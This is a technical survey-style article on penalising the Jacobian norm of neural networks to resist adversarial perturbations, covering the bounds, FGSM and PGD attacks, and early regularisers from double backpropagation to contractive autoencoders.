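# Controlling the Jacobian norm of neural networks as a defence against input perturbations

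## Why the norm of a network's Jacobian limits the effect of a perturbation

The Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of its first derivatives, which give how fast each output changes with each input. If the Jacobian is small over a whole region, the outputs cannot differ much between any two points in that region, and a classifier whose outputs barely change gives the same answer. Since 1991 researchers have tried to give networks this property, at first to improve results on new data and later to defend against people who deliberately alter an input to make a network err.

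The argument uses elementary calculus, but it is easy to misapply. It depends on the Jacobian throughout a region, while a training procedure can measure the Jacobian with little compute only at single points.

### Classifiers and attacks

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit in z = f(x). During training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the logits alone determine the predicted class.

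The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the answer is right. (Part of the literature uses "margin" for a distance in the input space, which is a different quantity and much harder to compute. Here that quantity is always the distance to the decision boundary, the boundary being the set of inputs where two classes tie for first place.)

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network makes an error. Researchers write the changed input as x + δ and require the size of δ, measured in a chosen norm, to be at most a budget ε. Most work uses either the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean length, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one component, although neither accurately measures how noticeable a change is to people. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, for example, lets an attacker shift every pixel of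 an image by up to 8 of the 255 steps in the usual 8-bit encoding.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, once, and moves every component by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and after each one moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD repeatedly from random points around the input. For a handful of images they did 100,000 runs each, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as evidence and conjectured, without proof, that no attack relying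 on gradients alone would do much better.

The same paper put adversarial training into its standard form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over the weights: the average over training data of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ) ]

In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each training input and then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed input. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples in a similar way. The inner maximum is infeasible to compute for a deep network, and an attack finds only some value below it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and comes with no guarantee. A bound on the Jacobian instead puts an upper limit on the effect of any perturbation, including those that no known attack would find.

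### The Jacobian and its size

For a network with K classes and D input components, the input-output Jacobian J(x) has K rows and D columns. The entry in row k and column m is ∂zₖ/∂xₘ, so row k is the gradient of the logit zₖ. A network for MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, has a 10-by-784 Jacobian. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) both define the Jacobian this way, on the logits before softmax.

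J is the product of the layers' Jacobians, by the chain rule. In a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, input), this product consists of the weight matrices alternating with diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that mark which units are active (*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). J therefore stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then changes abruptly.

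Several norms reduce this matrix to a single number. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The argument here is based on the spectral norm ‖J‖₂, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, measured in Euclidean length. The Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm and at most √K times as large, which is about 3.2 times for ten classes.

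The gap between the Jacobian's Frobenius and spectral norms depends on the angles between its rows. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, give the extreme cases for a square matrix with M rows of unit length. If all the rows point the same way, both norms equal √M. If the rows are orthogonal, the Frobenius norm is still √M, but the spectral norm is 1. Limiting the Frobenius norm therefore also limits the spectral norm, but the limit can be stricter than necessary. Researchers mostly use the Frobenius norm because the spectral norm takes more computation.

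Other norms suit other attacks. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares penalties on the Frobenius, spectral, infinity and two-to-infinity norms of the logits' Jacobian. The two-to-infinity norm is the largest Euclidean length of any row. The Jacobian has one row per logit, so this norm is the most that any single logit can change per unit of ℓ2 perturbation.

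### From a derivative to a bound

To first order, a perturbation changes the logits by the Jacobian times the perturbation:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

The length of J(x)δ is at most ‖J(x)‖₂ times the length of δ, by the definition of the spectral norm. The argument most often appears in this form. For example, *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has a theorem that, for sufficiently small ε, the squared change of the output is at most ε²‖J(x)‖² plus terms of order ε³, and then drops the extra terms. Dropping them is correct in the limit as ε goes to 0, but real perturbation budgets are fixed numbers such as 8/255, and the theorem does not establish whether 8/255 is sufficiently small for a given network.

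An exact statement is available at almost no extra effort. Walk in a straight line from x to x + δ, and let t run from 0 to 1 along the way. At each point the rate of change of the logits with t is J(x + tδ)δ. Adding up these changes gives

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ) δ dt

The length of the integral is at most the integral of the lengths, and each length is at most ‖J(x + tδ)‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂. Hence

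‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ · max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ‖J(x + tδ)‖₂

This holds for perturbations of any size, with no neglected terms. Sokolić and colleagues prove both lines. They take the maximum over a larger set, the convex hull of all possible inputs, though the proof uses only the segment. They write the integral of J along the segment as a single matrix, the average Jacobian between the two points, which maps the input change exactly onto the output change. However, the bound depends on the Jacobian at every point on the segment, rather than only at x as in the first-order version.

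A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, either over all inputs (the global constant) or within a region such as a ball around x (a local constant). For a differentiable function on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean length is the largest spectral norm of J in that region. The bound above therefore means that the output change is at most the local Lipschitz constant times the input change.

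A global Lipschitz constant is convenient because it applies to every input, and networks that come with certificates depend on it. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) argues against using one. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Its global constant is determined entirely by the transitions, so it gives a poor bound at the inputs that matter, most of which lie far from them. In the paper's experiments, local bounds on the Lipschitz constant were up to eight times smaller than global ones, but the experiments covered only kernel classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. The same method extends to deeper networks in principle, but the computation required grows rapidly with each layer.

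### The distance to the decision boundary

A limit on how far the logits move is only half of what one wants, because the answer changes when one logit overtakes another. Let i be the correct class and j a rival. The gap between them is zᵢ − zⱼ, and its gradient g = ∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ is the difference of two rows of J. To first order the gap after a perturbation is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) + g · δ

The attacker has to bring this to zero. Among all perturbations of Euclidean length r, the one that points straight against g lowers the gap the most, by r‖g‖₂. The tie therefore comes at

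r = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖g‖₂

One repeats this for each rival class and keeps the smallest distance. The nearest rival may not have the second-highest logit, because the gap between a lower logit and the top one may shrink faster as the input changes.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an attack based on this formula. The attack computes the nearest boundary as if the logits were linear and steps to it. Because real boundaries curve, it then recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats the process until the label changes.

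The link to the norm of the whole Jacobian takes one more line. Since g is the difference of two rows, ‖g‖₂ is at most √2 · ‖J‖₂, which is at most √2 · ‖J‖F. Jakubovitz and Giryes derive the Frobenius version:

first-order distance ≥ margin / (√2 · ‖J(x)‖F)

This inequality is the main theoretical justification for penalising the Jacobian norm during training. Its right-hand side is a lower bound only on the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, so the true boundary can be closer than the bound.

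With an ℓ∞ budget of r, the attacker can move every component by up to r at once. The gap falls most when each component moves by r against the sign of the corresponding entry of g, which reduces the gap by r(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = r‖g‖₁. So the ℓ∞ distance is the gap divided by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

In general, the norm in the denominator is the *dual* of the norm that measures the attack. The dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ∞ is paired with ℓ1, and ℓ2 with itself. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) states the formula in this general form. FGSM applies the same calculation to the loss instead of the gap, which produces its sign function.

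To illustrate the difference between the norms, suppose an MNIST-sized input has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the margin is 5, and every entry of the gradient g is 0.1.

| Attack norm | Norm of g | First-order distance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 | 5 / 2.8 ≈ 1.79 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 0.1 × 784 = 78.4 | 5 / 78.4 ≈ 0.064, about 16/255 |

In this example, the perturbation of length 1.79 is the same as the one in the second row, because shifting each of 784 pixels by 0.064 produces a vector of length 0.064 × 28 ≈ 1.79. A distance of 1.79 can therefore be a small margin, even though no single pixel can change by more than 1. A shift of 0.064 is also realistic for an undefended network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reports that ℓ∞ perturbations below 0.1 are enough to change the answer of a well-trained LeNet, an early convolutional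 network, on over 90% of MNIST test images.

Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect. If each pixel independently moves up or down by 0.064 with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel, and the gap typically shifts by about 0.1 × 0.064 × 28 ≈ 0.18. The attacker needs a shift of 5, which is 28 standard deviations. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) identifies adversarial noise by the way the effects of its coordinates add up instead of cancelling.

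The choice of norm matters for defences too. If the gradient had the same Euclidean length of 2.8 but all of it sat on one pixel, the ℓ2 distance would still be 1.79. The ℓ1 norm would be only 2.8, so the ℓ∞ distance would also be 1.79, which is more than any pixel can change. Two gradients with equal ℓ2 norms can thus differ by a factor of √784 = 28 in the ℓ∞ distance they imply. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is 388. A penalty on the Frobenius norm, which is built from squares, therefore controls resistance to ℓ∞ attacks only within that factor.

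### A small Jacobian at one point

Everything in the last few paragraphs used the gradient at x and treated it as constant. Here is a case in which that goes badly wrong. Let the input be a single number and let the gap between two classes be

s(x) = 1 − 20 · max(0, x − 0.1)

which a network with one ReLU unit can compute. The gap equals 1 up to x = 0.1 and then falls with slope 20. At x = 0 the derivative is zero, so the first-order distance to the boundary is infinite. The actual distance is 0.15.

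The integral formula gives the correct result here. Between 0 and 0.15, the slope is zero for the first two thirds of the way and −20 for the last third, so it averages about −6.67, and −6.67 × 0.15 ≈ −1. But evaluating the formula requires knowing the slope along the whole path.

Hein and Andriushchenko turned the exact argument into a guarantee that needs no particular path. Choose a radius R. Find the largest value that the dual norm of the gap's gradient takes anywhere in the ball of radius R around x, and divide the gap by it. The class cannot change for any perturbation smaller than the result, or smaller than R if R is less, since the slope limit holds only inside the ball. Then pick the R that gives the best answer:

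α = max over R of min { R, minⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ) / max over the ball of ‖∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ‖q }

In the toy case, if R is just under 0.1, the function is flat within that radius, so the guarantee is about 0.1. (The theorem assumes a continuous derivative, but rounding off the corner slightly would provide one without materially changing the result.) A larger R includes the slope of 20, which lowers the guarantee to 1/20 = 0.05, the same as the global Lipschitz constant gives. The true distance is 0.15, so both guarantees are correct, but the local guarantee of about 0.1 is twice the global one.

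Penalising the Jacobian at the training inputs does not provide this guarantee. In the toy case, the penalty at a training input x = 0 is exactly zero, so it does nothing to change the function. The maximum Jacobian norm over a ball would reveal the problem, but for a deep network it takes a great deal of computation to bound and cannot be computed exactly at scale. Whether a penalty at the data points also flattens the function around them is therefore an empirical question.

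Jakubovitz and Giryes provide a little evidence on this. They measured the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on MNIST, both at the original inputs and at DeepFool's perturbed versions of them.

| Training | Norm at original inputs | Norm at perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.14 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0315 | 0.055 |

The penalty also lowers the norm at the perturbed points, to less than a third of the undefended network's. The reduction is proportionally smaller there than at the data, because the norm grows by 75% on the way to the boundary, compared with 34% without a defence. Adversarial training does not reduce the norm at the data, but it almost eliminates the growth away from them. These figures are encouraging but far from conclusive, because they are averages at the end points of one attack, and the bound requires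 the maximum over all points within reach.

The flat stretch also makes robustness harder to measure. The gradient at x = 0 is zero, so FGSM started there leaves the input unchanged, even though there is an adversarial example 0.15 away. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a vulnerable network look robust because the attack fails.

### The ratio of margin to norm

The distance also depends on the margin, the numerator of the formula, so reducing the Jacobian norm does not always increase it. If all the logits in the 784-pixel example are divided by ten, every entry of the gradient drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and the Jacobian norm falls tenfold. A penalty on the squared norm, which Hoffman and colleagues use, falls a hundredfold. But the margin also drops, from 5 to 0.5, so the distances are still 0.5 / 0.28 ≈ 1.79 and 0.5 / 7.84 ≈ 0.064. The network predicts the same class for every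 input, perturbed or not. Only its probabilities change, as they would if one raised the softmax "temperature", a number by which some versions of softmax divide the logits.

Cross-entropy discourages a network from lowering its Jacobian norm just by shrinking its logits. In a two-class problem the loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), so shrinking the logits by a factor of ten, from a margin of 5 to 0.5, raises the loss from 0.0067 to 0.47. Jakubovitz and Giryes rely on this opposition to increase the ratio of margin to Jacobian norm, with cross-entropy enlarging the margin and the penalty reducing the norm. This is reasonable, but neither term measures the ratio, and some of the reduction in the norm may come from a change of scale that moves no decision boundary. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the ratio itself into the loss, where rescaling the logits has no effect.

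Neither the Jacobian norm nor the margin is enough on its own to judge a network's robustness. Hoffman and colleagues report an average Frobenius norm of 32.9 for an MNIST network trained without regularisation, at 98.9% test accuracy. Jakubovitz and Giryes report 0.14 for theirs, at 99.08%. The two papers use different architectures and pixel scaling, so it would be wrong to conclude that one network is 235 times as robust as the other. A large margin can also mislead. Brau and colleagues note that a standard network can have a much larger margin at an input than a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant, yet lose that margin under a much smaller perturbation.

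### The gradient of the loss

Many defences penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, where others penalise the Jacobian of the logits. The two are easy to confuse, and the relation between them is exact. With i the correct class, cross-entropy is

L = −zᵢ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Differentiating with respect to a logit zₖ gives pₖ, minus 1 if k is the correct class. Write p for the vector of predicted probabilities and y for the label vector, which has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The derivatives with respect to the logits are then p − y, and the chain rule gives

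∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

The loss gradient is a combination of the rows of J, weighted by the entries of p − y, which measure how wrong the prediction is. The length of p − y is at most √2, so ‖∇ₓL‖₂ ≤ √2 · ‖J‖₂, and a small Jacobian norm guarantees a small loss gradient. The converse is false, because the weights can be tiny even when the Jacobian norm is large.

In the 784-pixel example with two classes, a margin of 5 means that the wrong class has probability 0.0067. The loss gradient is g times that probability, up to sign, so its entries are 0.00067 where those of g are 0.1. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the Jacobian ten times larger, but it reduces the probability of the wrong class to about 2 × 10⁻²² and the loss gradient to nearly zero. On correctly classified inputs, scaling the logits up therefore lowers an input-gradient penalty, while scaling them down lowers a Jacobian penalty.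 Neither change makes the network more robust, because the decision boundary does not move. Scaling up can also interfere with testing, since a gradient that small can round to zero in a computer's arithmetic and leave FGSM without a direction.

The same example shows that the loss can be strongly curved even where the logits are linear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. For an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.064, this predicts a rise from 0.007 to 0.040, but the attack reaches the decision boundary, where both classes have probability one half and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The approximation was more accurate in their experiments, where the first-order predictions, averaged over a dataset, came close to the measured damage. For a single input that the network classifies with high confidence, the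 loss gradient predicts the distance to the boundary poorly, and the gradient of the logit gap predicts it better.

Derivatives of the probabilities have the same weakness. Sokolić and colleagues mostly take the softmax output as the network's output, whose Jacobian is (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where diag(p) is the diagonal matrix with entries p. The factor in front of J goes to zero as the prediction becomes certain. Jakubovitz and Giryes cite earlier work in which using the Jacobian of the logits gave better generalisation than using the Jacobian of the probabilities, and they penalise the Jacobian of the logits.

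The loss gradient, Jᵀ(p − y), takes only one backward pass through the network to compute, however many classes there are. The exact Frobenius norm of J takes one backward pass per class, which Hoffman and colleagues consider prohibitive for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The earliest penalty of this kind, Drucker and LeCun's "double backpropagation" of 1991, used the loss gradient.

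## 1991–2012: derivative penalties for better generalisation

Researchers first penalised input derivatives to improve accuracy on inputs outside the training set, and none of this early work involved an attacker. A flexible network can fit a small training set exactly while its outputs vary wildly between the examples. A slightly altered image of a digit nearly always shows the same digit, so the network's outputs should hardly change, and adding a derivative penalty to the training loss encourages this.

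### Double backpropagation

The aim of Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, was to reduce the change in the output due to small changes in the input. They added to the training loss L the squared length of its own gradient with respect to the input:

L + λ‖∇ₓL‖₂²

The experimenter chooses the positive number λ. For the squared error ½‖y − t‖², with outputs y and targets t, the gradient is Jᵀ(y − t). (J here is the Jacobian of the network's outputs, which in networks of this period often came after a final sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). It is not always the Jacobian of the logits.)

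Ordinary backpropagation runs forwards to compute the activations and then backwards to find the derivative of L with respect to every weight. Continuing the backward pass down to the input gives g = ∇ₓL. Training then requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight w, which contains mixed second derivatives:

∂/∂w (½‖g‖²) = Σₘ gₘ · ∂²L/∂xₘ∂w

The order of differentiation does not matter, so the right-hand side is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient ∂L/∂w changes as the input moves in the direction g, with g held fixed. Computing it does not require the full matrix of second derivatives. One extra forward pass computes the rate of change of every activation in that direction, and one extra backward pass does the same for every backpropagated quantity. In 1999, Flake and Pearlmutter turned this into a general algorithm in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian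 with Respect to the Weights*. They found that each extra pass takes about as long as an ordinary one, so a training step takes roughly twice as long.

According to Etmann's *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019), Drucker and Le Cun derived their formulas only for a network with one hidden layer. Current software differentiates through the first gradient computation automatically for any architecture.

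Double backpropagation improved generalisation in character recognition. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) also reported in a longer paper, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, that the method produces smaller weights than ordinary training. Small weights keep sigmoid units near the middle of their range, where they respond almost linearly.

Weight decay, which shrinks weights by penalising their squares, takes much less computation than a derivative penalty, but Flake and Pearlmutter argue that the two penalties agree only when the output is linear in the weights. In a nonlinear network, a large weight can feed a saturated unit, one at the flat end of its sigmoid, and add almost nothing to the derivative.

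Like any input-gradient penalty, double backpropagation has little effect on inputs that the network already fits well, even when the Jacobian is large. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) mentions this limitation and penalises the gradient of each output instead. A penalty on the whole Jacobian still affects these inputs but takes more computation.

### Penalties in chosen directions

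Penalising the gradient in every direction is too crude, because some small changes to the input should change the answer. For example, a short extra stroke can turn one digit into another. For other changes, such as a slight shift or rotation, we know in advance that the answer should stay the same.

Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, published in 1992, penalised derivatives only along such known directions. Write s(α, x) for the image x rotated by an angle α. The tangent vector v is the derivative of s with respect to α at α = 0, and it has one entry per pixel. To compute it, they rotated a 16-by-16-pixel image by a tiny angle, smoothed it so that the grey levels changed continuously, took the difference from the original and divided by the angle. The product Jv is then the rate at which the outputs change as the digit begins to rotate, and the penalty is

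μ Σᵢ ‖J(x)vᵢ‖₂²

with one tangent vector vᵢ for each kind of transformation. Each product takes one forward pass through a linearised copy of the network, so the cost does not depend on the number of outputs. Because Jv is linear in v, a network whose outputs have zero derivative for horizontal and vertical shifts also has zero derivative for diagonal ones.

They tested the method on 480 handwritten digits, an easy set that a linear classifier can separate, and penalised the network's sensitivity to horizontal and vertical shifts. The training sets had between 10 and 320 images, and the test set had 160. They concluded that the method reduces how much training data a network needs.

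Their other experiment compared the penalty with training on distorted copies. A network with one input and 20 hidden units had to learn a function with three plateaus, either from several points on each plateau or from one point on each plus a zero-derivative constraint. Training settled after 1,300 sweeps through the data with the constraint and after 8,000 with the extra points. Each sweep was also shorter with the constraint (6 forward passes instead of 9), so training was about ten times faster overall. The explanation is that a slightly distorted copy contains almost the same information as the original, so the network learns little from it. This is plausible for larger problems too, although the experiment tested only a tiny one.

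Tangent propagation protects against arbitrary perturbations much less than a penalty on the full Jacobian does. Simard and colleagues also implemented a version with six tangent vectors, enough to generate every linear change of image coordinates. A 16-by-16 image has 256 input dimensions, so even that version leaves the derivative unconstrained in 250 independent directions.

In *The “weight smoothing” regularization of MLP for Jacobian stabilization*, Aires, Schmitt and colleagues (1999) studied approximation problems in which the user needs the network's Jacobian as well as its output. Low output error is not enough for these problems, so they added a criterion on the quality of the Jacobian during learning. Their networks approximated quantities that depend on a whole continuous function, and the researchers stabilised the Jacobian by smoothing the weights.

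A network can have low output error and still have inaccurate derivatives. A ripple of amplitude 0.01 and wavelength 0.01 in its output barely affects the error, but the ripple's slope reaches 6.3. Flake and Pearlmutter demonstrated the converse by training a network with ten hidden units only on the derivative of sin(3x) + ½ sin(10x). It matched the derivative very accurately but the function badly, as expected, because a derivative determines a function only up to a constant.

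### Training with noise

A simpler way to make a network insensitive to small changes is to add fresh random noise to each training input every time the network processes it. Sietsma and Dow found in 1991 that this can improve generalisation. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that adding small noise amounts to penalising the Jacobian.

Let the noise ξ have independent components with mean zero and variance σ². Write eₖ = yₖ(x) − tₖ for the error of output k, ∇yₖ for row k of J, and Hₖ for the Hessian of yₖ, the matrix of its second derivatives. A Taylor expansion gives the error on the noisy input:

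yₖ(x + ξ) − tₖ ≈ eₖ + ∇yₖ · ξ + ½ ξᵀHₖξ

Squaring this and keeping terms up to second order in ξ gives

eₖ² + 2eₖ(∇yₖ · ξ) + (∇yₖ · ξ)² + eₖ ξᵀHₖξ

Now average over the noise. The term linear in ξ disappears because the noise has mean zero. A product ξᵢξⱼ averages to σ² if i = j and to zero otherwise, so (∇yₖ · ξ)² becomes σ²‖∇yₖ‖₂², and ξᵀHₖξ becomes σ² times the trace of Hₖ, the sum of its diagonal entries. Adding up the outputs,

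average of ‖y(x + ξ) − t‖₂² ≈ ‖y(x) − t‖₂² + σ²‖J(x)‖F² + σ² Σₖ eₖ tr(Hₖ)

Bishop's paper has an extra factor of one half in the last term, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect the conclusion. The function y = x² with target 0 provides a check. At x = 1 with Gaussian noise ξ, the average of (1 + ξ)⁴ is exactly 1 + 6σ² + 3σ⁴. The squared derivative contributes 4σ², the second-derivative term contributes 2σ², and the approximation drops 3σ⁴.

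The second-derivative term is awkward. It can be arbitrarily negative, so minimising the formula directly could send the network off towards extreme curvature. Bishop's main contribution was to show that one can leave it out. Suppose there are many examples at each x, with targets that scatter. Averaged over them, eₖ becomes yₖ(x) minus the mean target at x. Without noise, the network that minimises the squared error outputs exactly that mean. Noise changes the loss by an amount of order σ², which moves the best network by a similar amount, so the average error at the new minimum is also of order σ². The term multiplies it by a further σ² and is therefore of order σ⁴, which is negligible for small noise. What remains is

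‖y(x) − t‖₂² + σ²‖J(x)‖F²

The two training methods have the same minimum to this order, but their losses differ elsewhere. The argument also assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to output the mean target everywhere. The second-derivative term may not be small for a network that is half-trained or too small for the task, because such a network has systematic errors.

Large noise breaks the approximation. The earlier toy function is flat up to x = 0.1 and then falls with slope 20. At a training point x = 0 with target 1, its Jacobian penalty is zero. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 almost never reaches the slope, so it also adds practically nothing to the average squared error. With σ = 0.1, the noise passes x = 0.1 on about 16% of draws and adds about 0.30 to that error. Training with the larger noise therefore penalises a nearby steep slope that doesn't affect the Jacobian penalty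 at the training point.

In *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) worked out the higher-order terms that Bishop had dropped. They also proposed penalising the Jacobian at noisy copies of the training inputs, which gives separate control over the Hessian. When the Jacobian at x and the Hessian are both small, the Jacobian stays small for some distance around x.

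Bishop also derived a version of the penalty for cross-entropy. With sigmoid outputs yₖ and logits aₖ, it equals ½σ² Σₖ yₖ(1 − yₖ)‖∇aₖ‖₂². The factor yₖ(1 − yₖ) is 0.25 for an output of 0.5 and 0.0066 for an output of 0.9933, so small noise does little to flatten the logits where the network is confident. The same is largely true of an input-gradient penalty.

### Splines and Sobolev penalties

Statisticians had long fitted curves in a similar way. A smoothing spline is the function f that minimises

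Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − tᵢ)² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

Penalties built from integrals of squared derivatives of any order are called Sobolev penalties. In one dimension, Bishop's "Tikhonov regularization" is a weighted sum of them. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) explain training with noise by the same assumption, that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output.

The smoothing spline's penalty covers the whole range of x, and a neural network's covers only the training inputs. In one dimension this coverage gives a real guarantee, even for a penalty on the first derivative:

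(f(b) − f(a))² ≤ |b − a| · ∫ f′(x)² dx

If the integral is small, f cannot change much between any two nearby points.

The guarantee does not hold in high dimensions. A cone-shaped spike of height 1 and radius r in D dimensions has slope 1/r and volume proportional to rᴰ, so the integral of its squared gradient is proportional to rᴰ⁻². For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the integral is proportional to r⁷⁸², so halving the radius divides the penalty by 2⁷⁸². Even a penalty on the gradient over the entire input space, which no one could compute, would therefore permit narrow spikes because they add almost nothing to it. A penalty on squared derivatives can rule out these spikes only if it includes derivatives of order higher than D/2, which is 392 here. Limiting the maximum gradient would also rule them out, but these penalties limit an average.

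### Contractive autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns the input into a vector of hidden features, and its decoder reconstructs the input from them. Around 2011, researchers often trained an autoencoder on unlabelled data and then used the encoder's weights to initialise a classifier.

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, added λ‖J‖F² to the reconstruction error, where J is now the Jacobian of the encoder. The penalty alone would make the features constant, but the reconstruction error prevents this because the decoder cannot reconstruct different inputs from the same features. The paper also set the decoder's weights to the transpose of the encoder's. Otherwise the encoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking its features, and the decoder could enlarge them again.

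With one layer of sigmoid units, hᵢ = sigmoid(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ), the derivative of feature i with respect to input j is hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)Wᵢⱼ. Squaring and summing gives

‖J‖F² = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

This takes about as long to compute as the reconstruction error, so a full Jacobian penalty is practical for a single layer. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights or by saturating the units, which makes hᵢ(1 − hᵢ) nearly zero.

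Rifai and colleagues used several methods to pre-train a classifier with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST. They measured the Jacobian norm and the share of saturated units after pre-training, and the test error after further training with labels.

| Pre-training method | Test error | Average ‖J‖F (× 10⁻⁴) | Saturated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive autoencoder | 1.14% | 0.73 | 86% |
| Denoising autoencoder, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 0.86 | 18% |
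| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 2.50 | 79% |
| Denoising autoencoder, masked pixels | 1.57% | 7.87 | 68% |
| Autoencoder with weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 13% |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.78% | 17.5 | 50% |

A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted one. By Bishop's argument, small Gaussian noise penalises the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction, so this method's second place is unsurprising. The contractive autoencoder beats it by only four of MNIST's 10,000 test images, while its lead over the remaining methods is much clearer. The two autoencoders reach similar Jacobian norms with very different shares of saturated units.

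On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the contractive autoencoder had a larger lead, with 47.9% error against 49.0% for the next best method and 55.5% for a plain autoencoder. Rifai and colleagues point to the strong correlation between the Jacobian norm and the final error. This correlation is suggestive, but it is based on six methods for one dataset and five for the other, and these methods differ in many ways besides the norm.

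Two stacked contractive layers had the lowest error on four of seven harder image tasks, compared with three-layer models of other kinds. They did badly on digits over a background of random noise, with 10.9% error against 6.7% for stacked Boltzmann machines. Insensitivity to small changes around each image evidently did not make the network insensitive to large random variation.

The paper also includes an early measurement of how the features change away from the training data. Rifai and colleagues took an image, chose random points at distance r from it, and divided the distance between the feature vectors of the image and each point by r. For the contractive autoencoder, this ratio first rose with r, up to about the largest distance between two training examples, and then fell as units saturated. The features were thus flattest close to the data, where the penalty acted. A follow-up,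 *Higher Order Contractive auto-encoder* (2011), added a penalty on the Hessian to extend the flat region.

Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, later examined whether training could make gradients small at the data points while leaving large changes in the output elsewhere. In their experiments on real and synthetic tasks, gradient descent instead found solutions that generalised well. This is good evidence about typical new inputs, but not about the atypical inputs an attacker would choose.

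### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

By 2012 these methods had produced lower test errors, and theory connected them with stability under small random noise. Random noise has far less effect than an attack of the same size, as in the 784-pixel example, and Bishop's formula gives the factor for a whole Jacobian. To first order, noise with variance σ² per component changes the outputs by σ‖J‖F (as a root mean square), and the noise vector has a length of about σ√D. A perturbation of the same length in the worst direction changes them by σ√D · ‖J‖₂. The ratio between the two is

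√D · ‖J‖₂ / ‖J‖F

which lies between √(D/K) and √D for a network with K outputs. For MNIST that is between 8.9 and 28.

Penalising ‖J‖F reduces both effects, so the early methods may well have given some protection. The published experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test images and, for the contractive autoencoder, the average response to random displacements. The autoencoder's penalty applied only to the hidden features during pre-training, and Rifai and colleagues did not report the Jacobian of the finished classifier.

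Double backpropagation computes ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at every training step. Drucker and Le Cun used this gradient to adjust the weights. FGSM uses the same gradient to perturb the input, but this kind of worst-case test became standard only after the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013.

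## 2013–2016: adversarial examples and the first derivative-based defences

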